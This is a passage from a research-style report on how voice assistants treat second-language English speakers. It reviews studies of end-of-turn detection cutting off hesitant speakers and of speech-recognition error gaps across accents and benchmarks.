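| 6 | how much is (0.2) 5,000 (0.5) 435 euro (1.0) equal to – | 1.0 s | an amount in pounds |
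| 7 | how much (0.3) dollar (0.3) is equal to 5,400 (0.4) and 35 euro | 0.4 s | the right amount in dollars |

Wu and colleagues timed the pauses but had no record of when the microphone closed, so any explanation of the interruptions is an inference. Because an answer takes time to prepare, the assistant could have treated a pause as the end of the speaker's turn but started talking only after the speaker had resumed. That would explain why several answers interrupted speakers in the middle of a number.

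Attempts 1, 2, 3 and 6 fit this explanation if the threshold is somewhat under a second. Attempt 6 is the most convincing because the assistant gave the same amount in pounds as it had for attempt 4, even though the speaker went on to say "equal to" after a one-second pause. The assistant had probably processed only the words before the pause.

Attempt 5 doesn't fit, because its only timed pause lasted 0.3 seconds, and pauses of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in other attempts did not end the turn. The speaker had given the wake phrase twice, which may have disrupted the timing. The voice activity detector could have missed a softly spoken word and so registered a longer silence than the researchers did. Or the assistant may have used the words as well as the silence to judge whether the speaker had finished, and treated "how much is four" as a complete question.

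Some longer pauses also passed without a cut-off. Another participant, using the smart speaker, said "how to", paused for 0.8 seconds, said "pronounce" and paused for 1.1 seconds before continuing. The device replied with a pronunciation, so it must still have been listening after the first pause. It was probably still listening after the second, because the reply included an attempt at the name. The speaker and the phone may have had different settings, but one fixed silence threshold cannot explain all the recordings.

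The wording of the requests may also have mattered. "How much is 5,435 euro" is a complete question, and in attempt 6 the long pause came right after it, so even a patient human listener might have started to answer. In attempt 7 the speaker put "dollar" near the beginning, which left the sentence incomplete until the final word. But the pauses were also shorter, perhaps because the speaker had practised the number several times, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

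### Cues in the voice

Speakers usually signal the end of a turn before they fall silent. They may lengthen the last syllable, speak more quietly or change pitch. An endpointer that uses these cues can respond quickly when a speaker has finished and wait longer when they are hesitating.

Arsikere and colleagues built such a detector in 2014 from measurements that take little computation: pitch, loudness, speaking rate and the steadiness of the sound just before a pause. It used no speech recognition and no information about the speaker. After 100 milliseconds of silence, its equal error rate was 20%, meaning that at one setting it misclassified a fifth of the final pauses and a fifth of the others.

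Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, found that these cues carry over well between languages. This matters because an English detector might otherwise misread people who carry the intonation of their first language into English. The study trained small sound-based detectors on telephone calls in English, Spanish, German, Mandarin or Japanese and tested each on the other four languages. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen turn ending above a randomly chosen moment of ongoing speech, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using a detector trained on another language lowered the AUC by only 0.017 on average.

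Mandarin transferred about as well as the non-tonal languages, although the researchers had expected it to be difficult because its speakers already use pitch to distinguish words. A threshold set on one language also worked on the others, with false-alarm rates between 3.5% and 6.5% against a target of 5%.

The study does not report results for second-language speech. When the same person resumed after more than half a second of silence, Sharon and colleagues counted the silence as a genuine end of turn. By that rule, an assistant would be correct to reply when a Mandarin speaker paused for one second to search for the word "Fahrenheit". The results make it less likely that foreign intonation alone confuses a detector, but they provide little evidence about long hesitations, which are much of the problem.

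### A second check before closing the turn

Another approach keeps the fast endpointer but checks its decisions. *Two-Pass Endpoint Detection for Speech Recognition* (Raju, Khare and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Amazon's Alexa researchers in which two detectors run side by side. One uses the sound, the other is part of the recogniser, and either can signal that the speaker may have finished. A small additional model then processes all the sound and recognised words so far, and the system ends the turn only if this model confirms that the speaker has finished.

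On commands to voice assistants, the additional check reduced early cut-offs by 16%. The median delay stayed at 300 milliseconds, but the 99th-percentile delay rose from 1,110 to 1,320 milliseconds. In a separate set of 91 hours of requests that an earlier endpointer had cut off, often after a hesitation or an incomplete phrase, the check prevented about a third of the early cut-offs. On longer, more conversational speech, which is how people tend to talk to voice agents, it reduced them by only 1.5%.

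The system also closes the turn once a pause reaches 1,740 milliseconds, regardless of the additional check. The Mandarin speaker's 1.8-second pause in attempt 2 would have exceeded that limit, although that speaker was using a Google product. A limit makes sense because the microphone might otherwise stay open indefinitely, but it also cuts off speakers who search too long for a word, even when their sentence is clearly unfinished.

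### Judging whether the sentence is complete

The words themselves are an obvious cue. Liang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Speech Endpoint Detection with Regression Targets*, compare "what's the weather" with "what's the weather in Seattle next week". A speaker is more likely to continue after the shorter phrase, so an endpointer should wait longer there. The researchers, several of them at Meta, estimated the expected pause after each opening phrase from millions of recorded requests and adjusted it for the speaker's pace:

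$$T_S = T_T \times R$$

*T*ₜ is the expected pause after those words, *R* is how long this speaker took to say them relative to the average, and *T*ₛ is the expected pause for this speaker. If people typically need up to 0.6 seconds after "what's the weather", a speaker who took 1.5 times as long as average to say those words would get up to 0.9 seconds. These estimates served as targets for training the endpointer, which works from sound alone when in use.

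Adjusting for pace should suit L2 speakers, who tend to talk more slowly, but matching phrases may not, because the method required identical wording. It treated "what is the weather" and "how is the weather" as unrelated. One of the Dublin participants began a request with "what weather in the next". Few native speakers would begin that way, so there would be little or no data on how long people pause after those words.

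On clear, fluent smartphone recordings, the new endpointer cut off about 3.4% of requests with a median delay of 120 milliseconds, while a conventional model needed 160 milliseconds for the same accuracy. On smart-glasses recordings with background noise and many disfluencies, it cut off about 15% of requests with a median delay of 350 milliseconds, and 10% at 500 milliseconds. The smart-glasses requests were nearly twice as long, so disfluency explains only part of the difference. The training and test recordings came from the same people, so the results would probably be worse for new speakers.

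Liang and colleagues counted cut-off requests instead of using word error rate. A user has to repeat a cut-off request whether the interruption came near the beginning and lost many words or near the end and lost few.

*Turn-Taking Prediction for Natural Conversational Speech* (2022) describes a Google speech recogniser with separate outputs for a speaker who is pausing to think and one who has finished. *TurnBench* (2026) compared endpointers, which detect when a speaker has finished, on spoken conversations. Those based only on sound level or voice activity exceeded the benchmark's limit on false alarms, in which a pause is mistaken for the end of a turn, while those that also used language cues stayed within it. Two modes of OpenAI's voice system that differ only in their endpointing had sharply different false-alarm rates, so a developer's choice of setting can greatly affect how often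 the system interrupts a hesitant speaker.

Words alone are much less useful, at least in Turkish. *TurnTurk-GPT* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested text-based detectors on transcripts of the same six video calls. One was from LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents and lists Turkish among the detector's languages. Tested only at moments of silence, it scored an AUC of 0.54 at distinguishing finished turns from pauses. A Turkish language model with no training in turn-taking scored 0.63.

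At its recommended threshold for Turkish, the LiveKit detector predicted a finished turn at 85.5% of the words that came before a pause. A product would combine the detector with a silence timer, so this isn't the rate at which users would be interrupted. LiveKit has released a newer version that uses sound as well as words.

According to Bayrak and colleagues, assistants interrupt because speakers often pause after a grammatically complete clause and then add more. The words up to that point are the same whether or not the speaker continues, so improving how the detector processes language would not solve the problem.

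In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak and colleagues found that training a model on the calls themselves could shorten the 1.38-second wait by about 0.1 seconds without interrupting speakers at more pauses. Simple timing information, such as how long the speaker had been talking, was about as informative as the words, and the two worked better together. Both papers rely on under two hours of conversation. They provide evidence about the limits of text as a cue in one language, but not about L2 speakers.

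### Models that listen while they talk

Full-duplex models process incoming speech while producing their own. In principle, such a model could answer quickly and stop as soon as it detected that the speaker was continuing. A wrong guess that the speaker had finished would then be less disruptive.

Every model that *FLEXI* (2025) tested, except Moshi from the French laboratory Kyutai, took over at around 90% of users' pauses. *FLEXI* attributes this to an aggressive strategy that also lets the models reply quickly when users have actually finished speaking. Newer models may behave differently.

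Recovering is also difficult once an agent has answered too early. A speaker who continues the original sentence is now interrupting the agent, which has to distinguish this from a listener's "uh-huh", which should not stop it. *TurnBench* found that the two are indistinguishable at first. Some systems reacted within about 0.2 seconds, but one of these detected only 11% of interruptions and another reacted to nearly half of the "uh-huhs". Systems that waited longer, about a second in two cases, detected between 87% and 95% of interruptions. An L2 speaker who tries to carry on may therefore have to talk over the agent for a second before it stops, and some will give up.

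Developers also face commercial pressure to make assistants answer quickly. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, found that none could match the 200-millisecond gaps of human conversation, and set looser limits so that current systems could score at all. It also penalises interruptions. If developers pursue human speed only by shortening the silence threshold, assistants will interrupt hesitant speakers more often.

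### Can a detector tell when a non-native sentence is finished?

Detectors that use words learn what a finished sentence looks like from the speakers in their training data. If most of those speakers are native, a detector could misjudge non-native speech, either by treating an unfinished sentence as finished or by treating a finished one as unfinished.

The detector might respond too early. "How much is 5,435 euro" is a complete question for most speakers, but the Mandarin speaker was going to add "equal to" and a currency. The detector might also wait too long. Another participant's request, "how thirty two celsi degree counts in other way", was finished, but the detector might well classify it as incomplete. Responding too early is the worse error because it usually wastes the whole request, while waiting too long wastes a second or two.

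The Turkish work shows how much a detector can depend on grammatical details. Turkish sentences usually end in a verb, whose suffixes signal that the sentence is complete. When Bayrak and colleagues cut the last word of each turn to its first four letters, average precision, a measure of how well the model picks out real turn endings, fell by as much as 44%. Shortening another word in the turn made almost no difference. Learners often omit or confuse such suffixes. English has fewer of them, so an English detector would presumably depend on other features, such as word order.

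Misrecognition could worsen the problem, because in a working assistant the detector receives the recogniser's text. In the Turkish calls, automatic transcripts with a word error rate of 19.4% lowered the trained model's AUC across all words from 0.78 to 0.75. The drop is small, but a recogniser that makes more errors on accented speech would give the detector worse information about when to stop listening.

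However, many of the Dublin pauses came after "in", "to" or "turn down", where the sentence is clearly incomplete. A detector that used words should wait at these points, unlike a plain timer. Such a detector would probably help L2 speakers more often than it harmed them, though this guess is based on only a handful of excerpts.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by setting an endpointer to cut off, say, 3% of native speakers' requests, then running it on L2 speakers' requests for the same tasks and reporting the cut-offs and delays. Comparing pauses of equal length would show whether the wording caused errors beyond those that longer pauses explain. No such test seems to have been published. Related work such as *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) instead examines how fluently language learners converse with an AI partner.

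### Apple's test with people who stammer

The closest evidence comes from studies of other groups who pause in unusual places. Assistants also frustrated people with dementia by replying during short mid-sentence pauses, according to research reviewed in *Everything Counts* (2025). The best measurements come from an Apple study of people who stammer. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) began by surveying 61 of them, and 25 said that assistants cut them off often or always. Of the 57 who had experienced cut-offs, 44 thought that the system had mistaken a pause or a block (a moment in a stammer when no sound comes out, or only a gasp) for the end of their speech. One participant said the interruptions created "a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse".

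The researchers then tested Apple's endpointer on recordings of 41 people with a moderate or severe stammer. Each had recorded 121 commands in their own words, and most had also dictated a few messages. The endpointer used the length of the silence and the recogniser's estimate of whether a word was the last one to detect when a speaker had finished. Apple had set it to cut off 3% of requests from the general population. For the people who stammer, it cut off an average of 23.8%, and for seven of them it cut off more than half.

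The average can look acceptable even when some speakers have a rate this high. If one speaker in ten lost 23.8% of their requests and everyone else lost 0.7%, the overall rate would still be 3%. A company that checked only the average would have no reason to suspect a problem. This is one way a native-speaker default could arise in endpointing without anyone choosing it.

The endpointer calculates how likely it is that the speaker has finished, and closes the turn when that likelihood passes a threshold. Lea and colleagues set three higher thresholds without retraining the endpointer, based on recordings from a separate group of people with mild, moderate or severe stammers.

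| Threshold based on | Requests cut off | Median delay | Delay that 95% of requests stay within |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stammer | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stammer | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stammer | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The smallest change removed about four-fifths of the cut-offs and added 1.2 seconds to the median delay. Each further change removed fewer cut-offs and added at least another half-second.

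These percentages can't be used as estimates for L2 speakers. People who stammer generally have trouble saying a word they know, whereas L2 speakers may have trouble finding a word they can say. Cut-offs correlated most strongly with blocks (0.64), which L2 speakers do not ordinarily have. They were also associated with fillers, but fillers were rare in the recordings and a large share came from one participant.

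Setting an endpointer on one population and then using it with people who pause longer probably has the same effect on L2 speakers. Retuning should also reduce cut-offs for them, since a higher threshold can never cause more. The added delay would be a problem if it applied to everyone, because the native speakers in Dublin already complained that Google Assistant was slow.

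## Why accented English is misrecognised, and by how much

Even when an assistant lets people finish speaking, it may misrecognise their words. Since 2018, most comparisons have found more errors for second-language speakers of English than for speakers of standard American English. The gap ranges from a few percentage points to more than twenty, depending on the recogniser, the speaker's first language and whether the speaker was reading aloud or talking freely.

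### How a recogniser chooses its words

A recogniser combines two kinds of evidence: the sound itself, and how often words occur together in its training material. The classic method picks the word sequence *W* that makes this product as large as possible for a sound *X*:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} \; P(X \mid W)\, P(W)$$

The first term is the probability of the sound if the speaker said *W*. The second is the probability of *W* before any sound arrives. The recogniser can therefore choose a common phrase that is a mediocre match to the sound, while a rare one needs a close match.

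Suppose the cook asks for an alarm in "fifteen" minutes, the only other likely word is "fifty", and people ask for fifteen three times as often as fifty. A second-language speaker may drop the final *n*, stress the first syllable, or both. The odds in this table are illustrative.

| Pronunciation | Odds from the sound | Odds from usage | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* and stress both clear | 10 to 1 for "fifteen" | 3 to 1 for "fifteen" | 30 to 1 for "fifteen" |
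| *n* missing | 2 to 1 for "fifty" | 3 to 1 for "fifteen" | 1.5 to 1 for "fifteen" |
| *n* missing, first syllable stressed | 6 to 1 for "fifty" | 3 to 1 for "fifteen" | 2 to 1 for "fifty" |

A speaker who drops only the *n* still gets the right alarm and never learns that the assistant nearly got it wrong. When both cues are missing, the usual wording can no longer make up for the pronunciation.

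McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, explains that "hybrid" recognisers divide this work among separate models. An acoustic model converts sound into phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), a pronunciation model combines phonemes into words, usually using a dictionary, and a language model predicts which words are likely to come next. Most newer recognisers are "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network does the whole job. They have no separate *P*(*W*) to inspect, but they still learn from their training transcripts which words tend to follow one another.

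In an extreme case that McGuire found, Whisper, OpenAI's open-source recogniser, inserted a whole clause that the speaker had never said into one transcript. McGuire had given Whisper the prompt "um, uh" to make it keep fillers in its transcripts. The inserted clause was about picking the right suitcase, which suited the story the speaker was telling.

Accent mostly affects the first term, the match between sound and words. Even multilingual recognisers have typically been trained on native speakers of each language, so their English data contain few people who learned English later. Accurately transcribed recordings of accented speech are also harder and more expensive to get.

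### Sound patterns from the first language

People tend to carry the sound system of their first language into English, which makes some recognition errors predictable. Choe, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes*, tested this on Otter, a transcription service that also supplies live captions for Zoom. They used 1,227 recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, in which people from many countries read the same short passage, so differences in vocabulary and phrasing could not affect the comparison.

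The researchers used a pronunciation dictionary to compare Otter's output with the passage sound by sound. If Otter wrote "asked" for "ask", they counted one extra sound rather than a whole wrong word, as they would have when calculating word error rate (WER).

| Speaker's first language | Passage | Otter's output | Relevant difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | thick slabs | techs lab | no contrast like the one between "bit" and "beat" |
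| Arabic | Stella | stealer | only three main vowel qualities |
| German | brother | product | no vowel like the first one in "brother" |

In "techs lab", besides the vowel change, the *s* at the start of "slabs" has moved to the end of the previous word, and the final *s* has disappeared. Vietnamese does not allow consonant clusters such as *sl* at the start of a syllable or *bz* at the end, so a Vietnamese speaker might well separate or shorten them. Both words count as errors in the WER.

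Otter also made significantly more cluster errors than average for speakers whose first language, such as Japanese, Korean, Mandarin or Arabic, allows no consonant clusters at either end of a syllable. Other errors involved pairs such as "bag" and "back", which differ in whether the vocal cords vibrate during the last consonant. These errors were rarest for speakers of languages that handle the contrast much as English does, such as German. They seemed more common for Mandarin and Cantonese speakers, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075).

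Choe and colleagues compared Otter's output with the printed passage, so if a reader stumbled or skipped a word, it counted as Otter's mistake. They also inferred which sounds Otter confused from the words it wrote, but those words depend partly on what its language model makes likely. For example, "brother" and "product" differ in several consonants, so the German speaker's vowel can't fully explain why Otter confused them.

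The study did not measure stress, but an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers found that Otter did worse for people whose first language uses tone, such as Mandarin. English speakers mark stress partly with pitch, which Mandarin speakers use to tell words apart, so stress might account for some of the difference.

In the earlier analysis, Otter also made fewer errors on the varieties of English it officially supports. That fits a native-speaker default, since those varieties are presumably better represented in the training data. But speakers' first language had a separate effect, so adding training recordings may not help every group equally.

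### Unusual phrasing and rare names

The second term in the formula, the probability of the words, can help or harm an L2 speaker. When a Mandarin speaker in the Dublin experiment asked for "katty porry", Google Assistant played Katy Perry. The singer's fame probably made her name likely enough to outweigh the pronunciation, though the music search may have corrected the name instead.

Speech recognisers use familiar word sequences to help identify words, and unidiomatic phrases give them less help. "What's the weather" is so common that a recogniser can be fairly sure of it even from an unclear recording. A request such as "how thirty two celsi degree counts in other way" contains few familiar sequences, so the recogniser relies more on how each word is pronounced. It may also replace an unusual phrase with a common one that means something else.

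It's hard to say how much this matters, because most of the tests described below use sentences that native speakers wrote and L2 speakers read aloud. Those tests measure the effect of pronunciation but largely leave out the effect of L2 phrasing. If unusual wording does cause errors, they underestimate how often recognisers get L2 speakers' real requests wrong.

Voice assistants can also misrecognise rare names when native speakers say them. In a 2018 test of Alexa, people read out a headline that mentioned China's president, Xi. *Amazon Alexa and Accented English* (Silge, 2018) includes two transcripts from speakers with a standard American accent. One has "gh" in place of the name, and the other omits it.

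*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, found that every system wrote names correctly less often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, but names made up only 183 of 10,776 words, so even that gap added 0.2 points to the system's word error rate. Much of the difficulty came from recordings in which a fan was running or the speaker whispered, and in quiet recordings no system had a clear gap.

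The formula predicts this pattern. Clear sound can outweigh a name's rarity, but when the sound is poor, the recogniser chooses more common words. An unfamiliar accent may affect recognition much as noise does, which would make names especially hard to recognise when L2 speakers say them. Few studies of accented speech report how many names a recogniser gets right, according to *Beyond WER* (2026).

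Names from their own language cause L2 speakers another problem. A Mandarin speaker might pronounce "Xi" as it sounds in Beijing, while a recogniser trained on English news would have learned an American newsreader's pronunciation.

### Early tests of Alexa and Google Home

In July 2018 the Washington Post published a test of the two leading smart speakers, which it ran with two companies. More than 100 people in nearly 20 cities took part, according to the full text on NDTV. One company, Globalme, asked people across the United States and Canada to say 70 set commands, such as "Start playing Queen", and checked whether the device responded correctly.

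Speakers of Chinese, Indian and Spanish backgrounds got an accurate response about 80% of the time. The devices understood people whose first language was Spanish 6% less often than people who grew up around California or Washington. Engadget's *Voice assistants still have problems understanding strong accents* (2018) reports smaller gaps in overall accuracy, 2.6% for Chinese accents and up to 4.2% for Spanish ones, perhaps because the comparison group was different. The gap was much wider for requests to play media, with 79.9% accuracy for Spanish accents and 91.8% for the comparison group. This may be because media requests contain many artists' names and song titles.

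The other company in the article, Pulse Labs, had people read three headlines to Alexa and reported about 30% more inaccuracies for non-native speakers. Silge, who did the analysis, measured inaccuracies by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The average was 8.7 changes for standard American accents, 9.6 for other native accents and 12.0 for non-native ones.

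The headline figure was plausible, but the evidence for it was weak. Only 20 of the 99 recordings came from non-native speakers, and the difference between them and the standard American group was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). Silge calculated that a reliable test would need about 90 recordings per group.

Moussalli and Cardoso, who study language teaching at Concordia University, reached a more favourable conclusion. In their earlier work, some beginners had trouble getting Amazon's Echo to understand them. They then had learners with accents of varying strength ask the Echo a fixed set of questions, and judged it by the accuracy of its replies. The Echo did well, and they considered it comparable to human listeners.

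This doesn't necessarily contradict the Post's test. The Echo can answer a question correctly if it recognises enough of the words, and set questions spare learners the work of composing their own. The learners also used various strategies to recover when the Echo misunderstood them, and a device that eventually answers correctly can still make more errors on the first attempt.

### Dictation apps and Whisper

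Later tests of consumer software found surprisingly low accuracy. *Speech-to-text applications' accuracy in English language learners' speech transcription* (Hirai and Kovalyova, 2024) tested five dictation tools on recordings of 30 L2 speakers. According to McGuire's summary, accuracy on read speech was 64% for Google's voice typing, 49% for Apple Dictation and 67% for the best tool, an iPhone app called Transcribe.

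In a 2019 study that he also cites, Google's voice typing was 89% accurate when L2 speakers read aloud. Google's recogniser is unlikely to have become that much worse in five years. The speakers, texts and scoring differed between the studies, and any of these could explain the drop. Comparing studies is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, found that Whisper was more accurate overall for native English accents than for non-native ones, and more accurate for American and Canadian accents than for British and Australian ones. Among non-native speakers, errors were related to the type of first language and to proficiency in English.

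McGuire gives Whisper's average error rate in Graham and Roll's study as 15.7% for speakers of 14 first languages, but suspects that this is too high. Like the Otter study, Graham and Roll's used the Speech Accent Archive, and he thinks it probably also scored transcripts against the printed passage. If so, when a speaker misread a word and Whisper correctly transcribed what they said, it was counted as an error.

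### Five recognisers in 2025

McGuire tried to avoid this by using recordings that came with human transcripts, and by correcting the transcripts of unscripted speech himself. He tested Whisper large-v3 and four commercial services, from AssemblyAI, Deepgram, Rev and Speechmatics. The recordings came from L2-ARCTIC, a collection with 24 speakers of six first languages. Each speaker read the same 100 sentences, and 22 of them also told a story from pictures.

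He reported match error rate (MER), which differs from WER only in the denominator, where inserted words (*I*) also count:

$$\text{MER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N + I}$$

If a voice assistant transcribes "set an alarm for fifteen" as "set an alarm for for fifty", the transcript contains one substitution and one insertion. WER is 2/5, or 40%, and MER is 2/6, or 33%. MER cannot exceed 100%, and it equals WER when there are no insertions.

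On read speech, Whisper averaged 5.4% and AssemblyAI 5.6%. Rev had the highest average, at 8.6%. The table gives the range across the five systems for each first language.

| First language | Reading sentences | Telling a story |
|---|---|---|
| US English | 0.6–0.8% | no recordings |
| Hindi | 2.0–3.9% | 4.0–8.3% |
| Korean | 3.3–6.1% | 5.3–8.6% |
| Spanish | 4.6–8.5% | 4.9–8.3% |
| Arabic | 4.7–8.2% | 4.8–9.2% |
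| Chinese | 5.3–8.6% | 9.3–14.5% |
| Vietnamese | 12.1–16.5% | 8.6–13.5% |

These results are good in absolute terms, but the recognisers did better on native speakers, getting only 0.7% of words wrong when they read McGuire's sentences. Whisper's error rate for L2 speakers was nearly eight times as high, although the difference was under five percentage points. McGuire describes the two best systems as reaching human-level accuracy because human transcribers in an earlier study got 5.8% of words wrong, but they were transcribing recorded audiobooks, not L2 speech.

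A low error rate per word can still affect many requests. If errors were independent, a 5.4% rate would put at least one error in 24% of five-word commands, compared with about 3% at the native speakers' rate. Whisper's 12.4% rate for the Vietnamese speakers would affect nearly half of such commands. Errors cluster, though, and most transcripts in the test had none, so the real shares are probably lower.

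Each language had only four speakers, two men and two women, so one person could shift a group's average a good deal. Vietnamese speakers in general may not fare as much worse as the table suggests. McGuire also removed every sentence with a word that wasn't on a list of 2,800 common ones, to get closer to what learners usually say. This excluded almost all names, so the results measure how well recognisers handle an accent on familiar words.

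The ranking changed for the stories, where Rev had the lowest error rate, at 6.3%, and AssemblyAI the highest, at 9.6%. This was partly because the human transcripts included fillers, so leaving out an "um" counted as an error. The speakers produced 157 fillers, of which Rev detected 152 and Whisper only 64. An assistant has little use for fillers, so some of Whisper's errors would do no harm in a command.

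Self-corrections are more of a concern. When speakers abandoned a phrase and tried again, the recognisers got 19% to 39% of the words in that stretch wrong. If someone says "set an alarm for fifty, no, fifteen", the recogniser has to transcribe both numbers and the "no" correctly.

### Sixteen systems over four years

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the accent gap closes without special effort as recognisers improve. It covered 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025. The oldest was Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and the others included three versions of Whisper, Google's Chirp 3, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen and several systems from Meta.

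They ran every system on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used in their own evaluations. Two sets came from L2-ARCTIC, one read and one spontaneous. Four came from ALLSSTAR, a Northwestern University collection in which students read short sentences, passages from *The Little Prince* and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other two were the Speech Accent Archive and a collection of British and Irish accents.

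For each set, the researchers took the highest average WER of any accent and subtracted the WER for a standard accent, which was southern British English for the British and Irish set and mainstream US English for the others. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

They then checked whether newer systems had smaller gaps, using a rank correlation (ρ) between release date and gap, where −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every release. The decline was statistically significant on only two of the eight sets, the British and Irish one (ρ = −0.75) and the read part of L2-ARCTIC (ρ = −0.60). But the best system for Vietnamese speakers in L2-ARCTIC still had a gap of about 10 points. On the British and Irish set, the gap grew again with each of the latest releases, and for the newest system it was back at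 the four-year average.

With 16 systems, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in size to be significant, so a moderate decline on the other six sets could have gone undetected. The eight sets are also not fully independent, because four come from the same group of students. The results are stronger evidence against a fast, steady improvement on these recordings than against a slow, uneven one.

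Progress was uneven partly because some later systems were worse than earlier ones. For each accent, Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the later one had a higher WER and averaged the increases. The average increase was larger for the worst-served accent than for the standard one on all eight sets, and significantly larger on six. On L2-ARCTIC sentences, it was 11.4 points for Vietnamese speakers and 3.9 points for US speakers.

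Some of this difference follows from the arithmetic. If a new system makes a third more errors for everyone, a speaker with a WER of 3% now has 4%, and one with 12% now has 16%. The second increase is four times as large in percentage points, although both are the same proportionally. The measure also leaves out improvements, which may be larger for speakers with higher WERs too. Even so, four extra errors per hundred words are a bigger nuisance than one.

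The transcripts printed in the paper illustrate two kinds of failure. Meta's MMS transcribed a Vietnamese speaker's "some of them have dinner engagements" as "some of them hapdiner engagements", which follows the sound closely but contains a non-word. Canary transcribed "the salt shaker is empty", said by a speaker of Nkore, a Ugandan language, as "the sword sheikah is empty". Here the system seems to have substituted known words, since the Sheikah are a people in Nintendo's Zelda games. An assistant's software could detect that "hapdiner" is not a word, but the same check would miss a real word that was transcribed in error.

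### Benchmarks as an unstated language policy

Metzger and colleagues blame the persistent gap on how developers test their systems. Developers compare recognisers using benchmarks, which are standard sets of recordings. In the technical reports for the 16 systems, the researchers counted 61 uses of a benchmark to evaluate English, of which 12 involved one designed with accents in mind. According to the paper's table, the reports on WavLM, MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual included no such benchmark. Every report covered mainstream US English, often in several situations, such as audiobooks, phone calls and lectures.

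Although no regulator or publisher requires these choices, the researchers argue that the choices work as a language policy because they determine which kinds of English a recogniser must handle before its developers consider it good.

Benchmarks have this effect partly because developers use them to catch accidental damage. A team that adds languages or features to a recogniser will check that its scores on the usual tests have not fallen much. The team will notice a drop in performance on American audiobooks and can fix it, but a drop for Vietnamese speakers of English changes no score, so the team releases the system without fixing it.

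A benchmark that includes accented speech can still hide high error rates on it if developers report only an average. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has 29 hours of non-native English among 1,800 transcribed hours. If WER on those 29 hours rose by 20 points, the average for the whole collection would rise by about 0.3 points. A benchmark can also cover many languages and still leave out L2 speakers. FLEURS covers 102 languages, but its creators recruited native speakers for each one, and Metzger and colleagues found that its English sounded like mainstream US English.

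### How well the argument holds up

The 9-to-26-point range describes the worst-recognised accent in each set, and most L2 speakers will do better. Choosing the worst group also exaggerates its disadvantage somewhat. ALLSSTAR has 102 L2 speakers of 21 first languages, or about five per language. Among 21 groups that small, one will probably have a high error rate partly by chance, because it includes someone who mumbles or reads badly. The bottom of the range comes from Irish English, which is a native accent rather than an L2 one, and all the Irish speakers in that set were men.

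The gap between native and non-native speakers is even less certain for spontaneous speech. L2-ARCTIC has no native speakers telling the story, so one of the researchers recorded it, and every non-native version is compared with that single recording.

The series also mixes systems built for different purposes. The paper's most dramatic figure is a 65-point increase in WER for Nkore speakers between Whisper Large v2 and MMS, the next system by release date. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and acknowledged in its own report that Whisper was more accurate on some standard tests. A company choosing a recogniser for English commands would look at the best available system, which need not be the newest, and McGuire's results suggest that the best ones do well on L2 speakers reading common words.

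The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions, which focus on the average L2 speaker in one study and the worst-served group in the other. Both used L2-ARCTIC. McGuire's results for Whisper imply a gap of nearly 12 points between the Vietnamese and American speakers, close to the 10 points that Metzger and colleagues found for their best system.

It is unclear whether the choice of benchmarks causes the gap. MMS and Omnilingual, whose developers used no accent benchmarks, were involved in several of the largest setbacks, but both are also massively multilingual, which could equally explain their weaker English. Whisper still has a sizeable gap, although its developers used four accent benchmarks out of 14, more than any other team. A shortage of accented training data could produce the same pattern even if every developer tested for accent.

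The claim about accidental damage is more convincing than the claim about cause, because it assumes only that developers can't notice a drop they don't measure. It is also easy to act on. A company could test each new version on a fixed set of L2 recordings, report results for the worst group separately, and hold back any release that worsens them. The later section on training covers ways to improve the recognisers themselves.

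### Commercial systems on accented conversation

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of commercial systems, reports worse results for them. The team collected ten hours of YouTube speech, mostly unscripted conversation, for each of six English accents. They favoured recent videos, which the systems were less likely to have trained on. The table gives WER for seven of the 15 systems they tested.

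| System | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Singaporean | Scottish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 17.4% | 33.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 28.2% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 16.8% | 8.1% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 16.6% | 31.3% |
| Google Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.6% | 8.3% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 66.1% | 17.1% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 17.3% | 7.9% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 27.2% |
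| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 18.7% | 11.8% | 25.6% | 20.1% | 18.8% | 36.4% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 13.0% | 7.2% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 12.5% | 24.3% |

Error rates depended heavily on the system. On the same Chinese-accented recordings, GPT-4o Transcribe had five times the error rate of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Azure did well with Filipino and Singaporean speakers but badly with Indian speakers, whom most other systems transcribed with few errors.

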